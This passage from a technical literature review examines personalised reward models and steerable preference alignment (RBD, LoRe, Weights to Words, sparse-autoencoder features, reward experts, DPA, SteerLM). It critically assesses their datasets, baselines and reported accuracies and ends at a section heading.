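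### What the personal weights add

Community Alignment comes from a study of 15,000 participants in five countries. Eldagla and colleagues kept English-language users with at least 50 usable pairs and sampled 200 of them, who had a median of 225 pairs each. They used embeddings from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, and held out whole conversation turns for testing so that no turn supplied both training and test pairs.

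The model's own reward head predicts 64.0% of the held-out choices. RBD does better by 3.0 percentage points, averaged over five random seeds and all ranks from 5 to 20. Removing every personal part lowers accuracy by 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the whole improvement comes from the shared direction. A one-point gain from the personal parts would have been about five times that standard deviation.

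Eldagla and colleagues later tried nine penalties from 0 to 16 and found no personal gain at any of them, which is evidence against the objection that the penalty of 10 shrank the personal parts too much for them to help. That penalty was the largest in the original tuning grid, although scores in the grid differed very little. The run without a penalty is weaker evidence than it seems. When λ_δ is zero, the loss is lowest with w̄ at zero and only the personal parts contributing, so training must have stopped long before the minimum if the shared direction still accounted for all of the performance. The results for the people with the most data are more convincing, since the 37 users with at least 250 pairs also gained nothing from personal weights.

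Results were no better for new users. The researchers fitted V and w̄ on 140 users, froze them, and learned only δ_u for each of the other 60.

| Choices from the new user | Pretrained head | Shared direction only | With personal weights | Change from personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
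| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The shared direction works as well for new people as for those it was fitted on. Personal weights never improve on it. With five choices, they lower the result by about 1.2 points, though across three seeds that loss is within one standard deviation of zero. DRMs needed the same number of choices for their large gains on attribute-labelled pairs, where each "user" was a single consistent criterion.

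PRISM has about a tenth as much data per person, with a median of 15 test pairs per user across 1,029 users. The shared direction also beats the pretrained head here, by 63.3% to 59.0% in a single fit. A user's own direction predicts that user's choices no better than a randomly chosen stranger's does, though this would be weak evidence by itself with so few choices per person.

RBD's lead over LoRe on Community Alignment is weaker evidence about personalisation. LoRe memorised its training data, getting 99.5% of training pairs right but only 61% of test pairs, and finished 3.2 points below the pretrained head. Eldagla and colleagues had switched off LoRe's optional pull towards the pretrained head, calling this the setting most favourable to LoRe. Since LoRe did worse than the head, leaving the pull on would probably have helped it here.

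### Planted preferences

If RBD finds no personal preferences, that could be because it is unable to detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data they knew contained such preferences.

They first created 60 simulated users, each of whom likes a few of ten qualities and dislikes a few others. Each user judged about 240 pairs drawn from the same 1,200 machine-written answers. At least two users disagreed about the winner in 37% of the distinct pairs, so no single direction could predict every user's choices. A single shared direction predicted 52.2% of held-out choices correctly, while each user's own fitted direction predicted 91.1%. On average over four seeds, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 points, compared with roughly zero on the real data.

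This test is relatively easy, however. The simulated users' preferences are exactly linear in the embedding that RBD uses, and the researchers left out close calls, so the true directions predict every choice. Even then, RBD matched only about half of the users to their own direction rather than another user's, so identifying what someone wants appears to be harder than predicting their choices.

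For the second test, they planted a preference in PRISM itself. They assigned the users to two groups with opposite tastes along a chosen direction, then replaced each real difference vector's component along that direction with one whose sign matched the user's group. Each user had only 15 pairs, but that can be enough: accuracy rose from 54% without the planted signal to 83% with a signal half as long as a typical difference vector.

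They can be enough, at least for a very strong preference. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction is typically 1/64 of its length. The planted signal was therefore about 32 times as strong as what the real data would normally contain along such a direction, and the only other strength tested was eight times stronger still. A realistic test would lower the signal until RBD could no longer detect it, which would show how weak a preference the method can find.

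Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that weaker individual preferences, or preferences encoded in some other way, could still be present. These could plausibly have been missed for two reasons. The embedding comes from a network trained to output one general score, so little in its training favored keeping information about matters of taste. A fixed direction also can't represent a preference that changes with context, so someone who likes short answers about train times and long ones about grief would look like someone with no preference about length.

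### The shared direction as a vector and as a judge

Since the shared direction carries all of the measurable gain, it would be useful to know what it means. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with directions for eleven concepts, each derived from pairs of answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to differ in one quality. Seven of the eleven align with the shared direction more closely than random directions do, but the alignments are tiny. The best match, confidence, has a cosine of 0.077, which accounts for 0.6% of the shared direction's squared length.

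The concept directions also vary with the model that writes the contrasting answers. When a second model wrote them from the same prompts, the two versions of a concept had an average cosine of 0.67. For "repetition" the cosine was −0.25, so a preference direction that aligns with one version may point away from the other. Labeling a preference direction by its nearest concept therefore partly reflects which model wrote the examples.

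The shared direction depends on which users are in the sample. Eldagla and colleagues fitted it separately on two halves of 941 Community Alignment users, and the two vectors had a cosine of only 0.37. But the vectors' scores for held-out pairs correlated at 0.92, and each vector predicted choices almost equally well. Presumably, most of the 4,096 dimensions vary so little between real answers that the vectors can differ in them without ranking anything differently. This is harmless when choosing among finished answers, but it would be a problem when adding the vector to a model's activations, where those dimensions may have effects of their own.

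The direction also transfers poorly between datasets. On Community Alignment, the PRISM direction predicted 59.8% of choices, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained head.

The paper also reports that no single fixed direction matches the population direction, and that an ordinary logistic fit reaches only 64.9% on Community Alignment, compared with 70.5% for the population direction. But the population direction is itself a single fixed direction, so a logistic fit could in principle have found it. The difference must come from how the researchers regularised and stopped the two fits. Careful logistic regression on the pooled choices, without user identities, may well match everything RBD gained here.

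### LoRe's published accuracies

The null result conflicts with the results in the LoRe paper. Bose and colleagues split PRISM's users into two groups of 643, fitted V on one group, and learned weights for each user in the other from fewer than four examples. They report that LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of the new users' choices, compared with 61.0% for a single shared reward.

Eldagla and colleagues report that, according to private correspondence with the LoRe researchers, a preprocessing bug affected the published accuracies. The released code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so rejected answers reached the model in brackets and quotation marks, and a reward model could identify the preferred answer by punctuation alone. After they corrected the formatting, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, the same level as the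 pretrained head. They also found that the code had loaded an internal column of the network instead of the reward head, so the baseline was wrong too.

This account is second-hand, and the April 2025 paper reports the original figures without a correction. The account also doesn't fully explain those figures. A formatting clue that yields 98% should have raised the shared-reward baseline just as much, but the paper reports 71.0% for LoRe and a much lower figure for that baseline. Perhaps the published experiments used different code from the release.

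However, independent evidence points to the same conclusion. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) reran LoRe in *One Adapts to Any* as a baseline for their own method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM). Both teams averaged their results over 20 random splits of PRISM's users.

| Method on PRISM, all users | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 58.0% | 59.5% |
| One shared reward | 62.5% | 64.4% |
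| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.0% |
| MRM, same embeddings | not tested | 64.9% |

LoRe does slightly worse than no personalisation in the second column, as do most of the other personalised methods that Cai and colleagues tried. MRM, which learns a starting point for the weights and adapts it to each user with one small step on that user's choices, beat the shared reward by half a point. The paper's headline figure of 65.3% comes from a newer embedding model. No ablation keeps the learned starting point but removes the personal step, so even the half-point gain may come from a better shared reward.

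The evidence for personal weights is somewhat stronger on Reddit posts, where 40 annotators compared pairs of summaries. With 50 to 150 training pairs per annotator, MRM gained 1.0 to 1.2 points over the shared reward and LoRe gained 0.5. Bose and colleagues had reported gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points for LoRe on data from the same source. In their tests, LoRe's largest advantage over other personalised methods was on PersonalLLM, which simulates each user as a weighted mixture of ten reward models. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, so the simulated users have exactly the structure that LoRe assumes.

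Lee and colleagues disagree that personal weights have little to offer. They argue that earlier methods fail because they estimate each user's weights in isolation and treat the estimate as certain. Their method represents a user as a probability distribution and gives more influence to choices that reveal more about the user. It also makes less confident predictions when the basis rewards differ. Suppose an answer's lead over the alternative is 3 under one reward and −1 under another with equal weight. The average lead is 1, which normally means a 73% chance that the user prefers the answer. Their formula divides the average by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the variance of the leads, here 4, and this lowers the chance to 65%.

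LoRe reports beating every baseline, including a reward shared by all users, on PRISM, the Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM. It also retrains the whole network that produces the embeddings, whereas RBD keeps it fixed. If frozen embeddings fail to capture differences in personal taste, retraining the network should produce a gain. Replacing every user's weights with the average, as in RBD's test, would show how much of LoRe's gain is personal.

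### How different the users need to be

Kang approaches the problem from theory and asks when the choices of a group of users are enough to learn the qualities they care about. His model has the same form as LoRe, with a shared representation and a list of weights λ_u for each user. Suppose that the learned representation of an answer is wrong by a vector g. The error changes user u's reward by λ_u · g, so its visibility in the whole group's choices depends on

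average over users of (λ_u · g)²

If a representation overstates warmth by one and understates brevity by one, then g = (1, −1). The rewards for the warmth user (1, 0.2) and the brevity user (0.2, 1) are off by 0.8 and −0.8, so the average squared error is 0.64 and the two users' choices will reveal the mistake. If both users instead have weights of (0.6, 0.6), the warmth and brevity errors cancel exactly, and no number of their choices will reveal it.

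Kang's diversity condition requires that every error capable of changing some user's best answer be detectable in this way. It holds whenever the users' weights span all the dimensions. Kang then considers a learner that refits its model after each choice and samples answers with a preference for those that currently score highest. Its regret is the total reward that users lose because its top-ranked answer was not their favourite. Under the diversity condition, regret stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs. Kang also proves that if the condition fails, the regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

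The second half of this result may add nothing, because its condition seems to hold automatically under Kang's other assumptions. He assumes throughout that the set of possible models is closed and bounded, and that each user's best answer beats the runner-up by a fixed margin. Under these assumptions, an error that becomes undetectable for every user leaves everyone's rewards almost correct, and the margin then keeps each user's best answer the same. His theorem for learning from a fixed dataset lists only these two assumptions and does not mention diversity.

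The theorems also cover only the regret of users in the original group, so a mistake about a quality that none of them cares about adds no regret. For new users, requiring the weights to span every dimension is still a sensible rule of thumb.

In Kang's simulations with ten users and ten dimensions, the best of three runs made its last mistake after 102,781 rounds, or about 10,000 choices per user. The Reddit annotators made about 3,750 choices each, by far the most of anyone in the datasets above.

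## Weights to Words: preference dimensions with names people can edit

Principal components come without names, and a column fitted to users' choices has no fixed meaning to name. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) first have a language model propose dimensions in words, then look for the direction in an embedding space that matches each one. People can therefore read what the system has inferred about them and correct it.

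The method starts from words because choices are ambiguous. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wants small classes, but Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, and nothing in a Bradley-Terry model favours one explanation over the other. Language models can usually generate plausible reasons for a choice, so Wojtowicz and colleagues use one to narrow down the possible explanations.

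### From reasons to a direction

The method needs a collection of options from one domain. For moral dilemmas, the researchers used 300 actions from DailyDilemmas, a dataset of everyday ethical conflicts. One of the resulting dimensions is privacy, which emerges in five stages:

1. The program draws 100 pairs of actions, some with similar embeddings and some with very different ones. A pair might set confronting a colleague in a meeting against speaking to them alone (an invented example).
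2. Qwen3-32B, an open language model, gives five reasons for choosing each action. The prompt asks for short, general tastes that don't mention the actions themselves, so a reason might be "values discretion". This produces about 1,000 reasons.
3. The same model merges the reasons into about 50 themes, then condenses the themes into named dimensions with a description of each end. Privacy runs from "Public" to "Private", and its high end covers actions that "preserve personal boundaries and avoid public scrutiny".
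4. The model compares actions on privacy alone, with about 30 comparisons per action. It judges each pair twice, in both orders, and the program discards verdicts that change with the order. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the remaining verdicts gives each action a privacy score, s.
5. Ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights, finds the vector v that best predicts these scores from the embeddings. It minimises the sum of (s − v · φ)² over all the actions, plus α‖v‖². Scaled to length one, v is the privacy direction.

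The embeddings come from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that turns text into 4,096 numbers. No human judgment enters at any stage.

The last stage is hard to check because a linear function with 4,096 weights can reproduce almost any list of scores for only 300 actions, so a close fit would prove little. Wojtowicz and colleagues choose the penalty α by testing on left-out actions, but they don't report how well the directions predict the scores of new actions. They also compare each direction with the difference between the average embeddings of high-scoring and low-scoring options. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.80 for privacy and 0.56 to 0.70 for the film dimensions. But both vectors come from the same scores, so their agreement can't show that the scores measure privacy as people understand it.

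### How much the named dimensions cover

Wojtowicz and colleagues also ran the method on films, wines and language-model answers. The dimensions for answers include conciseness, structure, emotional resonance, depth and formality.

| Domain | Options | Dimensions | Share of variance covered | Relative to PCA with as many components | Average independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 300 | 10 | 15.1% | 57.8% | 0.88 |
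| Films | 100 | 10 | 14.6% | 46.8% | 0.84 |
| Wines | 100 | 15 | 17.2% | 53.0% | 0.90 |
| Language-model answers | 50 | 15 | 6.2% | 14.4% | 0.54 |

The covered quantity, which the paper calls "choice variance", is the variance of the difference between the embeddings of two randomly drawn options. Its calculation doesn't use anyone's choices, so low coverage is not necessarily a fault.

The comparison with PCA is also a harsh test for the language-model answers. The embeddings of 50 answers can vary along at most 49 directions, so 15 principal components capture a large share of the variance, about 43% here. If the answers respond to different prompts, much of that variance will come from differences in topic, which a preference dimension shouldn't capture.

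The overlap between the dimensions is a bigger problem for a user who wants to edit them. A dimension's independence is 1 when the other dimensions don't predict it at all, and 0 when they determine it completely. Practicality scores only 0.38, so the other 14 dimensions account for 62% of its variance. The list includes similar pairs, such as practicality and actionability, or conciseness and efficiency. When two dimensions nearly coincide, a person's choices can't show which one they care about.

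### Combining choices with edits

To build a profile, the method first projects each choice onto the named directions. If z is the pair's difference vector and the columns of V are the directions, then u = Vᵀz has one number per dimension. The numbers measure how much more private, efficient or traditional the chosen action was than the rejected one. The model ignores every other difference between the two options, so it has only ten weights to learn.

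After each choice, the interface shows the three dimensions on which the options differ most, relative to each dimension's range. It proposes a reading of the choice, such as "You value Privacy". One group of participants could keep or remove each reading. Another group could change the level of each reading on a five-step scale, which ran from "downplay" to "prioritize" for dilemmas and from "prefer to skip" to "love" for films.

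Each level stands for a number, with neutral at 0, and removing a reading also counts as 0. Averaging these numbers over the trials in which a dimension appeared gives that dimension's entry in a second list of weights, θ̄. The program rescales θ̄ to the same length as the weights fitted to the choices alone. The final weights θ minimise

−Σ log σ(u · θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The sum over the person's choices is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The λ term keeps the weights small, and the μ term pulls them towards the edited profile, so the edits have no effect when μ is zero.

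Suppose someone picks the more private action in several dilemmas because it is also the kinder one. The choices alone would give privacy a positive weight. If the person removes "You value Privacy" each time, θ̄ is 0 for privacy, and the fit has to put more weight on other dimensions that could explain the same choices.

However, accepting every proposal also changes the fit. The proposals come from the person's choices, so accepting them all makes θ̄ a coarse version of the person's average difference vector. Pulling the weights towards that average might improve a fit to 20 noisy choices even if nobody read the labels. A control that accepts every proposal automatically would separate this effect from the value of the edits, but the paper doesn't report one.

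### The experiments on dilemmas and films

Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 450 people for the dilemmas and 449 for the films. Each person made 20 choices, about which action was "more ethical or understandable" or which film they would rather watch right now. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups of about 150. They measured accuracy by fitting the model to 19 of a person's choices and predicting the one left out.

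| Group | Comparison | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Named directions against random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Keep or remove | With edits against without | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change the level | With edits against without | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Every gain in the table is statistically significant, but the small loss is not. Five points correspond to one more correct prediction out of 20, so changing the levels added about one correct prediction for every two people.

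The random baseline is easy to beat. Ten random directions out of 4,096 capture on average 0.24% of the variance, against about 15% for the named ones. PCA is a stronger baseline, and the named dimensions did better than PCA on dilemmas and about equally well on films. Using dimensions that people can read therefore did not reduce accuracy. The paper doesn't compare the named dimensions with a penalised fit to all 4,096 numbers, which would be the usual alternative.

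The gains from edits depend on how much weight the model gives them. The figures above use values of μ and λ chosen using data from other participants. With the values used during the experiment, the gains fell to 1.8 and 1.1 points on dilemmas and to 0.1 and 0.5 on films, and only the 1.8-point gain was significant. The researchers recommend a pilot with about 50 people before using the method in a new domain.

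It is also unclear whether θ̄ excluded the edits attached to the choice under test. A dimension appears in about six of the 20 trials on average, so those edits could make up a sixth of its entry and reveal part of the answer. The keep-or-remove group showed no gain on films, which suggests that any such leak was small.

In all four editing groups, participants preferred the profile that included their edits, by 0.47 to 1.37 points on a six-point scale. The preference was strongest for films, even though the edits had hardly improved accuracy at the settings that produced those profiles. Participants may have preferred the edited profiles simply because they recognised their own corrections.

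The paper leaves largely untested whether the dimension labeled "privacy" matches what participants understand by privacy. Before the main task, each participant did five practice trials, choosing which option ranked higher on a named dimension and then learning whether the model's scores agreed. The agreement rate would be the most direct check of the labels, but the paper doesn't report it. The gains from edits are indirect evidence that the labels are meaningful, since edits to meaningless labels should only add noise. Repeating the analysis with labels attached to the wrong directions would show how much of the gain depends on their meaning.

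Neither experiment used language-model answers, and neither generated text from the profiles. The directions come from a separate embedding model, so they could help rank finished answers but not directly steer the model that writes them.

### Features found first and named afterwards

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a list of features and how to rebuild each input vector from a few of them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained one on each of seven public preference datasets. The input vectors were the differences between the embeddings of paired answers. Each autoencoder has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.

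To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs of answers in which the feature is strong and describes how the answers differ. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer has more of the described quality. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's values. The average fidelity was 0.33, and a correlation of that size accounts for only 11% of the variance. About 20 of the 32 descriptions passed a significance test. Principal components of the same data averaged 0.13, and only about five passed, so the components behind Decomposed Reward Models may also be hard to name.

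Movva and colleagues also had some Community Alignment annotators' written explanations of why they preferred an answer, which Weights to Words lacks. A language-model judge matched 60.4% of 5,000 explanations to at least one of the answer pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. This is good evidence that the names describe the texts, but weaker evidence about why annotators chose as they did. Active features and explanations both describe differences between the same two answers, while inactive features describe differences the pair doesn't have. Inactive features would therefore match less often even if the active ones had played no part in the choice.

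A name can describe the text correctly and still mislead readers about what people want. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Yet 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the examples suggest that these answers lost because sustainability had nothing to do with the prompts. Listing "dislikes sustainability" in a profile would be wrong for many of these people, and a model trained on that profile might avoid the subject even when someone asked about it.

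Movva and colleagues also used the refusal feature to correct a reward model's training data. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because the other answer complied with a harmful request. The researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no measurable loss on other tests. The feature had therefore identified choices that trained the model to reward unsafe answers.

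Named features also let developers personalise a model selectively. Community Alignment annotators varied most in whether they preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, and an estimated 18% of them did. Fitting a personal weight for this feature alone, from up to 16 conversations, raised AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, by up to 1.1%. The gain is small but statistically significant, whereas Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personal weights on the same dataset. Fitting a single feature chosen because it varies between people takes much less data than fitting a whole personal direction. It also lets a developer personalise the formatting of answers without changing their political slant.

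Other work finds sparse features inside a language model or a reward model. *SparseRM* (2025) selects features that distinguish truthful from untruthful answers and takes their labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. By the paper's count, only four of the top ten features concern correctness, and one of the ten is labelled "Concluding or summarizing statements", so a feature can apparently help predict truthfulness without being about truth. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses GPT-4o to label each feature in its model, SARM, from the texts that activate that feature. One label covers ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

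### Reward experts named after their prompts

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, look for interpretable structure in a reward model with several heads, called experts, and a router that weights the experts according to the prompt. With ordinary training, the router weights the experts almost equally and the experts end up much alike. The researchers added three penalties, which push the router to use few experts per prompt, keep all the experts in use across prompts, and discourage experts from scoring response pairs the same way.

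They tested this on Reddit posts from four broad areas, including cooking and fiction, and named each expert after the area most common among its prompts. Of the 50 test prompts routed most strongly to an expert, 84.8% came from its area, compared with 60.8% without the penalties. The penalties reduced accuracy in predicting preferences by 2.7 points. On a larger and more varied collection, descriptions of the experts had a fidelity of 0.38, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary mixture and 0.09 for SARM. Five human annotators also found the new experts' prompts more coherent.

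But these descriptions are about prompts. One expert is labeled "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", which describes when the expert matters but not what it rewards. The expert is a preference direction, but this label doesn't make it a preference dimension, because a user who turned it up would not know whether to expect shorter proofs or more careful ones.

Wang and colleagues come closer to naming what an expert rewards. They took criteria from Pitis and colleagues' data, such as humour and scientific rigour, and trained ten experts on prompts that stated the criterion. They noted which expert the router used most for each criterion, then removed the criterion from the prompt and raised that expert's weight by hand. At full weight, this corrected more than 60% of the pairs that the model got wrong without the expert. Raising a randomly chosen expert's weight also changed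 many choices, so part of the effect comes simply from differences among the experts.

The differences between experts are useful even without names. With 50 labelled pairs per criterion, adjusting only the router raised accuracy from 46.3% to 72.1%, while the ordinary mixture's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 53.5%. Wang and colleagues also trained a writing model on the adapted reward for two of the criteria. Its answers beat those of a model trained on the unadapted reward by 53.0% to 45.5% for creativity and by 52.0% to 44.5% for scientific rigour. The margins are modest, but this experiment evaluated generated text, which Weights to Words never did.

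### Probing for dimensions fixed in advance

The naming problem largely disappears when annotators have already rated answers on named qualities. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used two such datasets to build MRMBench, a test that covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the rating from a fixed reward model's embedding.

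On the easier version, with two classes per quality, the best reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.6%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model without reward training, averaged 75.2%, so a lot of this information was there before any reward training. Some of the scores may not reflect information in the embedding. Five reward models score exactly 90.9% on complexity, and three score exactly 82.2% on verbosity, probably because their probes nearly always predict the most common class.

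A successful probe shows that an embedding contains a quality, but not that the reward depends on it. Huo and colleagues try to show this dependence by grouping rated answers into clusters and measuring how far a new answer's embedding lies from the centre of each cluster. They interpret a short distance to the harmlessness clusters, for example, as a sign that the reward relies on harmlessness. But the distance is calculated without the reward head, so moving an embedding at right angles to the head can bring it closer to a cluster without changing the reward. The distances may still be a useful measure of confidence, and Huo and colleagues report that using them in training raised a model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, by 5.2 points.

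The ratings also don't record preferences. An annotator who marks an answer as verbose describes its length and detail, but a user may want more or less of both.

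## Directional Preference Alignment: a chosen direction in the prompt

*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) puts a user's preferences along named dimensions in the prompt as numbers, so that a model can tailor its answers to them. The method, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), trains a single model on many different weightings of helpfulness and verbosity. A user who wants shorter answers can then change two numbers without retraining the model.

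Later papers change most parts of DPA. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) writes the weights as percentages and replaces DPA's training procedure with reinforcement learning. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) moves the preference from the prompt into the model's parameters. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) leaves the released DPA model unchanged and prompts it with directions that were left out of its training.

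### Scoring an answer along a direction

DPA starts from two datasets of rated answers rather than from preference pairs. HelpSteer contains 37,000 answers that people rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, which GPT-4 rated. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on both datasets. The model is Mistral-7B, a small open language model, with a linear layer on top that returns ten scores between 0 and 100, five for each dataset.

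The rest of the method uses only two scores, helpfulness and verbosity. Helpfulness is the average of four UltraFeedback ratings by GPT-4 (instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness), and verbosity is the HelpSteer rating by human annotators.

If r is the pair of scores for an answer, a user's preference is a vector v of length one, and the reward is

v · r = v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity.

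Only the ratio of the two weights affects which answer ranks first, so an angle is enough to describe v. An angle of 0° means helpfulness alone, and negative angles favour brevity. Each v also corresponds to one direction in the reward model's embedding space.

Take two answers, A with scores of (80, 70) and B with scores of (74, 30). B is slightly less helpful and much shorter.

| Direction v | Angle | Reward of A | Reward of B | Preferred |
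|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | 80 | 74 | A |
| (0.8, −0.6) | −37° | 22 | 41.2 | B |

The order changes at about −8.5°, or v = (0.99, −0.15), where 6v₁ + 40v₂ = 0. A small weight on brevity is enough to change it because the answers differ by 40 points in verbosity and only 6 in helpfulness. So a user can't tell from the weights alone which quality will decide the outcome, because that also depends on how much each score varies between answers. Turning v from 0° to +45° doesn't change the order, since A leads on both scores.

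### Teaching the model what the numbers mean

An ordinary chat model has no examples of how an answer with a verbosity weight of −0.6 should read. DPA supplies them by rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which a model trains on the best of its own answers:

1. The program takes a prompt and draws five directions at random.
2. With each direction written in the prompt, the current model generates 16 answers.
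3. The reward model scores the 16, and the program keeps the one with the highest v · r.
4. Ordinary next-token training on the kept answers, each with its prompt and direction, produces the next model.
5. The process repeats on the other half of the prompts.

The writing model learns only from examples in which certain numbers come before a certain kind of answer, and it receives no scores. The first round needed a model that already responded to such numbers, so the researchers used an older method, SteerLM, to generate 80 answers per prompt. They ran four rounds, each taking about 60 GPU hours. Every round restarted from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, and original UltraFeedback answers made up about 15% of its training data to limit forgetting.

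The directions came only from the range between −45° and 0°, so the weight on verbosity was never positive. The reason given is that helpfulness and verbosity scores rise together, so training for helpfulness makes answers longer even when verbosity isn't rewarded. The range also excludes users who value brevity more than helpfulness. RLHFlow, which hosts the released model, suggests a helpfulness weight of at least 71 out of 100, the value at −45°. At −15°, the prompt would contain weights of 97 for helpfulness and −26 for verbosity.

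### Target scores and directions

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lets the user specify the scores an answer should get. It trained one model to rate answers from 0 to 9 on attributes such as humour and toxicity, and used it to label several hundred thousand conversations. A second model then learned to produce each answer from its prompt and ratings. Finally, the second model wrote new answers with quality set to 9, the first model rated them, and the second trained again on those answers with their actual ratings.

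With GPT-4 as the judge, the 43-billion-parameter version of SteerLM got a total score 4.2% higher than ChatGPT 3.5 on 80 prompts. Quality and helpfulness were set to 9 throughout, and all other attributes to 0. The result is evidence that the answers were good at that setting, but the test didn't measure whether the model followed other settings.

Wang, Lin and colleagues point out that the requested scores may be impossible to achieve together. Nobody can write a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that is as helpful as possible and has almost no words, and a model trained on achievable scores has no examples of how to handle such a request. A direction avoids this problem because some answer always has the highest v · r, although some trade-offs won't be selected by any choice of weights. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out another weakness: SteerLM's training doesn't enforce the requested scores.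 SteerLM 2.0 samples several answers and trains the model towards those that better match the request. A reimplementation in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) drifted far from its starting model and reached a very large perplexity, a sign of unnatural text, but it differed from the original in both data and training.

*Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) keeps the targets but applies them only to the qualities a user names. For example, a prompt might contain a tag asking for harmlessness at level 5. The training reward then subtracts the distance between the answer's harmlessness score and 5, and adds the answer's scores on the other qualities.

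Their best result is an average of 7.69 out of 10 over tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, against 6.71 for the strongest baseline trained on the same data. But that average combines three settings, each scored only on the test that it suits:

| Setting | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness at 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty at 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
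| Harmlessness at 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Best of each | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

No single setting beats the baseline. The tags clearly change what the model writes, and human raters largely agreed with GPT-4's scores (7.56 for the combined row). But someone has to choose the right tag for each prompt to get the reported average.

In the MIT master's thesis *Steerable Alignment with Conditional Multiobjective Preference Optimization*, Manyika (2024) also covered a range of trade-offs with one model, training it to imitate models that were each optimised for one attribute, such as helpfulness or humour. Manyika reports that evaluators preferred it to those separate models and to SteerLM.

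### Results scored by the training reward model

Wang, Lin and colleagues compared DPA with the fine-tuned checkpoint it started from and with two models trained from that checkpoint on the same UltraFeedback data: a SteerLM model and Zephyr-β. Zephyr-β was trained on preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. On 2,000 validation prompts and ten directions, DPA had the best combinations of helpfulness and brevity throughout, and each round of training improved on the last.

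However, the reward model that produced these scores had also picked the training answers. If real quality and the reward model's errors vary equally and independently among 16 answers, then on average half of the top-scoring answer's lead is error. Some errors are one-off and will average out in training, but others are systematic. For example, if the reward model overrates bulleted lists, four rounds of selection would teach the writing model to use more of them, and the same reward model would then score them as helpfulness.

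DPA's results were less impressive on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with its own answers. DPA beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO, which it had beaten by a large margin on the validation prompts. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4-turbo favor different qualities, and accept that fitting one doesn't guarantee success with the other. The two judges aren't fully independent, since GPT-4 provided the ratings behind the helpfulness score.

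Later work has also used this reward model for evaluation. Erdogan trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, separately on helpfulness pairs and on verbosity pairs. Each run yields a list of changes to the model's parameters, and a user can add the two lists in any proportion. The method computes the effect of these changes with a linear approximation around the starting model, so that the two should add up predictably. On 100 prompts, the answers scored higher on helpfulness under DPA's reward model, at similar or lower verbosity, than answers from ordinary DPO changes combined in the same way. The advantage was clearest when Erdogan raised the verbosity coefficient as high as 5, where helpfulness fell sharply for some of the ordinary combinations.

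This evaluation is less circular than DPA's, because the reward model had no part in choosing Erdogan's training data. But that model was trained on UltraFeedback, which also supplied the helpfulness pairs. Erdogan didn't test DPA, so the results don't show whether adding parameter changes works better than writing the direction in the prompt. Two unrelated vectors with millions of entries would be almost at right angles, so the near-zero cosine between the two lists of changes is weaker evidence that the preferences are well separated than the paper suggests.

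### Asking for more verbosity than training allowed

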